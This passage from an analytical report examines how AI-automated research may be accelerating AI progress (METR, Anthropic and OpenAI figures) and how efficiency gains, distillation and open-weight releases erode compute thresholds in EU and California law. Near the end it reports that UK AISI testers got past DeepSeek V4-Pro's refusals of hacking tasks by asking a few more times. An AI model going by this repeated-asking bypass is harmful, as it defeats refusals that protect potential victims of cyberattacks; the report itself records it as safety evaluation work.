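3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain at perhaps ten times.

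Cotra compares a tenfold gain of this kind to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more than researchers would gain from having nine assistants each, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person.

The first step depends on software's share of progress before the acceleration. If that share was s and the overall pace rises by a factor g, software progress has to speed up by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)/s. For a doubling of the overall pace, Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. Forethought's figures for 2025 (compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold) imply a share of about 42% and a factor of 3.4. Including the additional threefold gain that Forethought attributes to improvements after the main training run raises the share to 59% and lowers the factor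 to 2.7. So this step is reasonably safe if the overall pace really did double.

If the pace rose only 1.4 times, which is METR's figure with all developers included, software progress needs to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast to account for that. The second step then gives a gain in labour of about three times instead of six to nine. The labour figure is the square of the software speedup, so an error in the measured pace changes it a lot.

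The dispute about experiments also affects the second step. If research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute, and even a tenfold gain in labour would not have doubled the pace. METR's finding, if correct, is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments, they could have reached the same pace with a smaller gain in labour.

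Cotra calls the final tenfold figure very uncertain, but notes that it is consistent with what Anthropic's staff report. In October they estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up about twelvefold on average. The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

### Evidence from staff and code

Anthropic has published more systematic figures. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll answered by 130 employees on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It also says the eightfold figure almost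 certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

People's reports of their own productivity can be unreliable. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR 2026).

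The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it is out of date. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, but it no longer trusts the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones who gain most from it, so the experiment probably underestimates the benefit. It also became hard to measure reliably how long tasks took for people who run several AI agents at once. These problems have made the most rigorous method of measuring productivity hard to use.

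Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer researchers' productivity from how much code they produce. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that. In the simplest economic model, their research output is proportional to the square root of their code output. If they produce eight times as much code, they are √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

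Kwa's estimates range only from 2.75 to 3.07, depending on how well code can substitute for other work, such as deciding what to test. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to the rest of their job, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for them still to write eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made coding about four times as fast.

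The gain depends on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which reduces the gain to a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree.

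Kwa's estimate is far from Cotra's tenfold gain, partly because it is for the second quarter of 2026 and leaves out help with tasks other than coding. The two also disagree about how much labour it takes to double the pace. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research and development is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 3.5-fold gain in labour is enough to double the pace. Cotra requires a larger gain in labour because the doubling has to include the part of progress that comes from training compute, and because ideas have become harder to find in the meantime. A doubled pace is therefore consistent with quite different amounts of automation, and the tenfold gain is not a second measurement that confirms the first.

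OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use AI. Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, regardless of what it achieves. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese article on the same data. The median researcher was using about $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest users were using more than $7,000 worth.

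OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

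### What AI can do when people set the problem

Anthropic's tests of Claude suggest why individual gains could be so much larger than the overall one. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is close to ideal for AI because the goal is fixed and the score is a simple measurement.

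In a second, more open-ended test, Anthropic asked groups of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

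The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If that happens often, researchers will need the large experiments that Whitfill and Wu describe as a possible bottleneck.

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It picked 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked different models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. The results therefore show that models are getting better at such decisions, but not that they generally make better decisions than researchers. Anthropic says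 that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals.

METR's headline figure has the same limitation, because it relies on benchmarks with gradable answers. Those benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If so, uncertainty about the pace may grow even as evidence accumulates.

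### What a doubled pace means for the rules

If the pace of AI research doubled once and then held steady, some kinds of rules would still work. Developers would make two years of progress, measured at the old pace, between California's yearly reviews, and officials could probably manage that. The EU would have more trouble. Its AI Act took three years to go from proposal to final text, and developers would now make six years of progress in that time.

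Rules would fail within months only if the pace of AI research kept rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't compare them with the limits that Ord, Trammell and others describe. Past forecasts aren't reassuring either. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

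The findings already weaken the assumption that risk arises mainly after a model's release. Anthropic's staff could use its newest models for research while the public had only earlier ones, and METR needed data on those internal models to tell whether the acceleration was lasting or a single jump. An official who followed only public releases would have noticed the change later.

Anthropic's public August report gave an incomplete picture of how much AI had sped up its research. It said the speedup was substantial but less than a factor of two. The private version, whose contents readers learned in November, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

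An assessment of one company is much weaker evidence about whether the number of frontier developers will change. METR's two explanations for the lower figure for all developers concern how the index measures models, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. The assessment also gives no reason to think that the chip supply chain is becoming less concentrated.

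Compute thresholds are more vulnerable, because the acceleration did not depend on faster growth in training compute. If software progress at Anthropic is now 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as in Cotra's first step, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 16- to 27-fold a year, rather than Forethought's threefold. The company could then match a 10^26 FLOP model a year later with about 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. This is only an illustration, since better scores at the frontier don't prove that the compute needed for older capabilities is falling at the same rate. To check that rate, regulators would need the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw and Anthropic redacted.

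## How efficiency gains would weaken compute thresholds

A compute threshold stays where legislators put it, while the compute that a given capability requires keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g every year. After t years the same capability requires 10^26 / g^t FLOP. It requires a tenth of the original compute when g^t = 10, which happens after

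t = ln 10 / ln g years

California's limit of 10^26 FLOP is also ten times the EU's 10^25. If a capability at first requires a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, then t years later a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can have it, and soon afterwards so can models below both limits.

At the threefold yearly gain that Forethought cites, t is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. If automation doubled the pace of research, developers would make two years of gains in one, so the yearly factor would be 3 × 3 = 9 and t would be about one year. At ten times the pace, the yearly factor would be 3^10, or about 59,000, and t would be about two and a half months.

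The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, now thinks progress is much faster. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This guess includes post-training, the later phase in which a model learns to reason or follow instructions.

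The table shows how long it would take for a capability to need a tenth of the compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain | At that pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the 2026 interval) | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 4 months |
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 2.5 months |
| 10-fold (2026 best guess) | 1 year | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 50-fold (high end of the 2026 interval) | 7 months | 3.5 months | 3 weeks |

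The fastest rates in the last column could not continue for long. At a tenfold gain every five weeks, the 6 to 16 tenfold gains that Forethought assumes remain would run out in about 7 to 19 months. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in one year if AI research is automated. That would be a tenfold gain every 2.4 months, close to the rate for the threefold estimate at ten times the pace.

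The EU has the quickest legal route for keeping up. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission they won't object. Even if drafting took no time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six at the tenfold yearly rate, which officials could allow for. At twice the pace, it would fall tenfold in six months. At ten times the pace, it would fall about 300-fold in three months, so an amendment that had to wait that long would be badly out of date before it took effect.

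California is slower to change its threshold. After the Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendation, the legislature has to pass a bill, which normally takes effect the following January. In that year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall tenfold if the best guess for today's pace of efficiency gains is right, and a hundredfold if that pace doubled.

### Which efficiency figure to use

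Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ partly because they measure different things. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, distinguishes catch-up from frontier progress. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much software advances would improve the best models if compute stayed constant. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on frontier progress, but the formula above requires the catch-up rate, because a threshold fails when someone can reproduce a known dangerous capability using less compute than the threshold.

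To measure catch-up, Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and a range of benchmark scores. For each score, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The weighted average across scores was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about nine months.

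These results are noisy: the compute requirement fell twofold a year at one score level and nearly 30,000-fold at another. A commenter objected that a method with such a spread is unreliable. Developers may also tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case reaching an old score would take less compute than reaching the underlying ability. But the same commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute for one particular score would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP between September 2025 and September 2026, a 13-fold drop that Scher also thought quite likely.

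Estimates closer to frontier progress are lower. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale. They compared models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA families to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better software. Their central estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain each year, but it depends heavily on which family they used, since the three families gave about 4-, 5- and 20-fold. They also left out distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of stronger models and which are very important for catch-up.

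*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a figure of about 3.5-fold, based on METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, though it relies on only two model families to estimate the effect of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

Tenfold is a reasonable middle value, but the range is too wide to support a reliable revision schedule. At the low end of Ho's interval, a tenfold fall takes slightly longer than the three years the AI Act took to pass, while at the high end it takes about as long as adopting one delegated act.

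### Finding the leaders and catching dangerous models

A legislator might want a compute threshold to identify the most advanced developers, or to cover every model above a given level of danger. When a law is new, one threshold can do both, because the most capable models usually used the most compute. Efficiency gains then reduce the compute needed to reach that level of danger, so a threshold low enough to cover every such model would no longer single out the most advanced developers.

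*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why by distinguishing two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time. This helps large developers too, so they usually reach new capabilities first and have moved on to better ones by the time individuals can afford the old ones. The paper also counts gains from cheaper chips, which don't help a model stay below a limit set in FLOP.

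Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency then improves tenfold a year. Reproducing the capability would take less compute than California's threshold after about eight months, and less than the European one after 1.7 years. By then, the leading developers would be using nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP if their training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for the period since 2020. Officials could still use the thresholds to identify the leading developers, whose training runs would far exceed them, but would miss any developer who reproduced the dangerous capability efficiently.

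Automated research would shorten the 1.7 years without making the leading developers much harder to find. A developer with better algorithms and the same chips has a strong reason to train a better model rather than leave the chips idle. Even if its training runs stopped growing, they would stay above any fixed threshold they had already passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

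One exception is that a leader's newest model can use less training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis which found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This matters less for identifying companies in California, where anyone who has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. A more serious exception is a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that if extra capability stops making a model more dangerous, smaller developers can catch up with the leaders in how dangerous their models are. A threshold that picks out only the leaders would then no longer cover most of the danger.

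Officials would also learn less about the leading developers' models from the threshold. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, a developer could use 10^27 FLOP to train a model that would once have taken 10^29, but the reported figure would still be 10^27. Forethought expects rapid software progress to make compute-based measures outdated for the leading developers too, and thinks governments would have to monitor companies' research and test the systems they use internally. Officials could still use a threshold to choose which companies to inspect, even after it stopped indicating how capable those companies' models were.

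The two purposes also require opposite changes to the threshold. Officials who want to cover only the leading developers would raise it as training runs grow. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European figure to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. In the example above, this would let the dangerous capability fall below the threshold a year earlier. Officials who want to keep covering that capability would have to lower the threshold tenfold every year. After three years the European figure would be 10^22 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the law would cover a great many small companies and university groups.

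Some dangerous models would fall below compute thresholds even without efficiency gains. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warned that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

The example assumes that efficiency improves equally for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from the 2024 finding that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

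They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold. Other researchers' estimates for the changes they couldn't test added another factor of less than ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

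Next they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older network design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

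- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain.
- A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they included adds 2.6-fold.

Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,400-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance, both of which help more at larger scale. The 2024 study had considered such effects and judged them negligible.

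A small developer would have gained far less from better algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over roughly a decade, while chips would have become about 32 times as good under Moore's law. If so, the access effect would reach people with small budgets much more slowly than the average figures imply.

The result also affects the formula, because if a method helps more at larger scale, measured efficiency rises every year as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. That rise doesn't reduce the compute needed for a capability that today's methods have already reached. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured gains depend heavily on the baseline. One series of modern models gets about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary transformers. Anyone trying to build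 a dangerous model below a threshold would start from current methods, so some of the historical gain is irrelevant to them.

Other evidence suggests that thresholds are still eroding quickly. In Scher's data from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed for a given score fell fast even though transformers were already standard. Ho thinks most recent progress may come from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), tiny by current standards, so they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude. Their extrapolation also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The study is good evidence that small developers gained less from new network designs up to that year, but weak evidence that thresholds are eroding slowly now.

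Nor is it clear that automated research would follow the historical pattern. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest that researchers may have produced methods suited to large scale precisely because compute was growing. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones. The alternative is that large gains simply require large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation

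capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both equal 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until somebody uses more compute. In such a world, even brilliant automated researchers couldn't help a small developer do much below the threshold.

Efficiency gains matter most for a treaty that bans training above a certain amount of compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes such a regime and classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. As efficiency improved, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, which are harder to detect. The regime would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research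 to hold back progress for more than a few months.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a ban on large runs would itself slow some of this erosion, because researchers could neither use nor easily recognise methods that help only at scale. But the restrictions Barnett has in mind would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research, because they rely on governments tracking and interviewing the relatively few people able to advance the frontier.

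### Compute that the threshold does not count

A model's capabilities also depend on computing that a regulator either can't check or doesn't count. Compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, counts in law but can't be checked. California's statute includes reinforcement learning by name, and the AI Act's preamble includes methods meant to improve a model before deployment. However, Ho notes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend, so outsiders have little to compare a developer's report with.

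Efficiency gains can be large and sudden. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pre-training compute, or a year of progress at a rate of tenfold per year.

Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer a question. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts the compute users devote to inference, the running of a finished model. Someone could therefore make a model below the threshold more capable by letting it work for longer. But Barnett notes that if a dangerous result takes a great deal of inference, only people with large clusters could produce it, and governments might already be monitoring those clusters.

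That limit weakens as running a model gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

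The 13 does not belong in the erosion formula, because it measures the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them. It also reflects cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge. But Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and training compute may follow the same pattern. If it does, a threshold would become much less effective at covering models with a new capability within six months of that capability first appearing. The pattern may have a commercial cause, though, since a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

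Distillation lets one developer benefit from compute that another has already used. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. A regulator could add the two amounts together if both models belonged to the same company, but a rival that trains on a model's public answers has no figure for the original model's compute to report. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around a threshold.

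Distillation mostly helps developers who are catching up. It can use less compute to reproduce what a stronger model does, but someone has to train the stronger model first, usually in a run well above the threshold. Distillation therefore makes dangerous models harder to detect with a compute threshold, but it doesn't hide the leading developers. The delay before others catch up may be short. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

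### Hooker's objection and the first-filter defence

Some critics think compute was a poor measure of risk from the start. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments' existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's main reason is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can add capabilities after training with little extra compute. Researchers also can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so there is no good reason to think risk begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached the threshold in the US executive order, so the rule rested on a guess about future models.

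Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argued that it should serve only as an initial filter for choosing which models officials look at, and that evaluations of those models should then inform what the developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

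This is a good answer to the complaint that the number is arbitrary, because if the filter catches a harmless model, its developer only has to file a notification and perhaps go through an evaluation. The answer is weaker against erosion, which makes the filter miss dangerous models. Officials can't evaluate a model they have never heard of, even where they have the power to designate models below the threshold. Rules that apply to companies instead of individual models would avoid part of this problem, because they would also cover a leading company's smaller models.

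How well the defence works therefore depends on how fast regulators can update the figure. If they can tolerate a threshold that is wrong by a factor of three, they have to revise it every ln 3 / ln g years, which is about six months at the tenfold rate. If the pace doubled, they would have about three months, the same length as the standard objection period for a European amendment. At ten times the pace, they would have 17 days.

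An automatic formula, which Ansari points out the AI Act lacks, would remove the delay, but officials would still have to choose an efficiency figure to put into it. Depending on which end of Ho's interval they used, the formula would set next year's European threshold at 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

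## Whether frontier development would concentrate or spread to many actors

If a model's FLOP count stopped indicating whether it was dangerous, officials could still watch the developers, provided there were only a few. Automated research could increase or reduce the number of developers.

### Why the leaders could pull away

A company with few chips can partly compensate by hiring brilliant researchers. Once AI systems do the research, a company adds researchers by running more copies, so its research labour depends on how much compute it has.

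Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) gives an idea of how much a compute advantage could matter. Suppose two companies have equally good staff, but one has ten times the compute. It can run more experiments, so its research goes about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If AI does all the research at both companies, and both use the same share of their chips to run it, the company with more compute also has ten times the labour. Its research then goes ten times as fast, even if its models are no better.

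A tenfold difference in compute between developers is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. There is too little data on total budgets to work out each developer's share.

The leaders also use their best models before anyone else can. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. It estimates a delay of 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable in 2026, assuming that the company finished training Mythos in mid-February. Safety testing may explain much of such a delay, but the developer can use the model for research in the meantime. If progress were ten times faster, 114 days would bring more than three years of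 progress at the old pace. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the leading companies' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, "almost entirely behind closed doors".

Rivals have usually caught up partly by learning the leaders' methods from papers, gossip and new employees. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months. Automation may weaken these channels. If AI systems devise most of the methods, fewer employees will understand them well enough to take them to a competitor. Developers also have more reason to keep methods secret if a rival could quickly use them, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's evidence.

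Finally, a lead can compound, but only if research keeps speeding up. In the earlier illustration with returns to research effort of 1.5, efficiency first doubles after four months. A developer that starts four months before an identical rival is therefore twice as efficient when the rival starts. It is about 75 times as efficient as the rival 28 months after its own start. If λ and β swap values, so that returns are below 1, the lead instead shrinks to about 1.5 times by the same point. Both calculations assume that the rival can't copy anything from the leader. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

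### A four-month lag at ten times the pace

Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If the frontier started moving ten times as fast and open-weight models stayed four months behind, that gap would represent 40 months of progress at the old pace.

The gap would take four months to reach its full size. One month after the acceleration begins, the leaders have made what used to be ten months of progress, while the followers are where the leaders were three months before it began. The gap is therefore 13 months. It grows by another nine months every month until it reaches 40 months, where it stays.

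On Epoch's capabilities index, the four-month lag equaled 8 points, or about 2 points a month. At ten times the pace, the same lag would equal 80 points. About 32 points separate the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The index may not mean much that far beyond today's models, but an 80-point gap would be far larger than any seen so far between competing developers.

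To stay four months behind, the followers would also have to speed up tenfold, four months after the leaders do. The table compares this case with two others at a point one year after the leaders speed up.

| What the followers do | Lag in calendar time | Gap in progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the old pace | About 11 months | 112 months |
| Stay four months behind | 4 months | 40 months |
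| Speed up tenfold at the same time as the leaders | 12 days | 4 months |

A government can tell from the lag how long it has before many others have a capability that a leader has just reached, and from the gap how far the leader could outmatch everyone else. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference between the two measures with data from June. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60.

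The gap in capabilities can grow even if the lag behind the frontier stays the same in months. If the pace at the frontier has doubled since 2025, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a four-month lag now equals eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

### How capabilities spread

Followers already benefit from efficiency gains. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released the previous August, scores 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Its estimate for GPT-5 is about 11 times higher, though Epoch calls that figure speculative.

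Distillation saves more compute because followers can reuse the answers they collect from a stronger model. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation that describes the project, found that distillation in China has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use.

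Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Narrow skills are easier to transfer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on PhD-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. Followers also still need to train their models through trial and error, which requires compute and suitable practice tasks. They can't distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

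An open-weight release spreads a capability much further, because anyone with suitable hardware can then use the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Safeguards built into the model offer little protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

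Theft could spread a model that its developer never meant to release. Someone who copied its weights would have the result of a very expensive training run and could use the model for AI research, but only with as many copies as their own chips could run. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a related case from 2024, in which the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Rapid progress would make a single theft less useful for competing at the frontier. If the leaders began moving ten times as fast, a stolen model would fall as far behind in one month as it previously would have in ten.

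Followers can also automate their own research, using their own models or open-weight ones, as soon as those are good enough, which might be only months after the leaders have such systems. This would help them avoid falling ever further behind, as in the first row of the table. But they would still have fewer chips to run their automated researchers on, and the leaders could use the same methods. A technique that makes everyone ten times as efficient leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged. Ho therefore doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can fully keep up, though he doesn't rule it out if someone finds a very large algorithmic improvement.

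### How far behind the followers are

Recent evidence does not show the lag clearly growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For hacking skills, it gives six to seven months in October 2026. In July 2026, AISI found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

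The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. American models set every new high on Epoch's index in that period.

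Cloutier and colleagues think a single average hides a cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead by finding a new way to make models more useful, then the others work out how it did so and catch up. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and about five to six months to match the models that began the current period, in which AI systems carry out long tasks as agents. Cloutier and colleagues say the catch-up time has halved with each period, but there have been only three periods, and they chose the models and benchmarks for each one.

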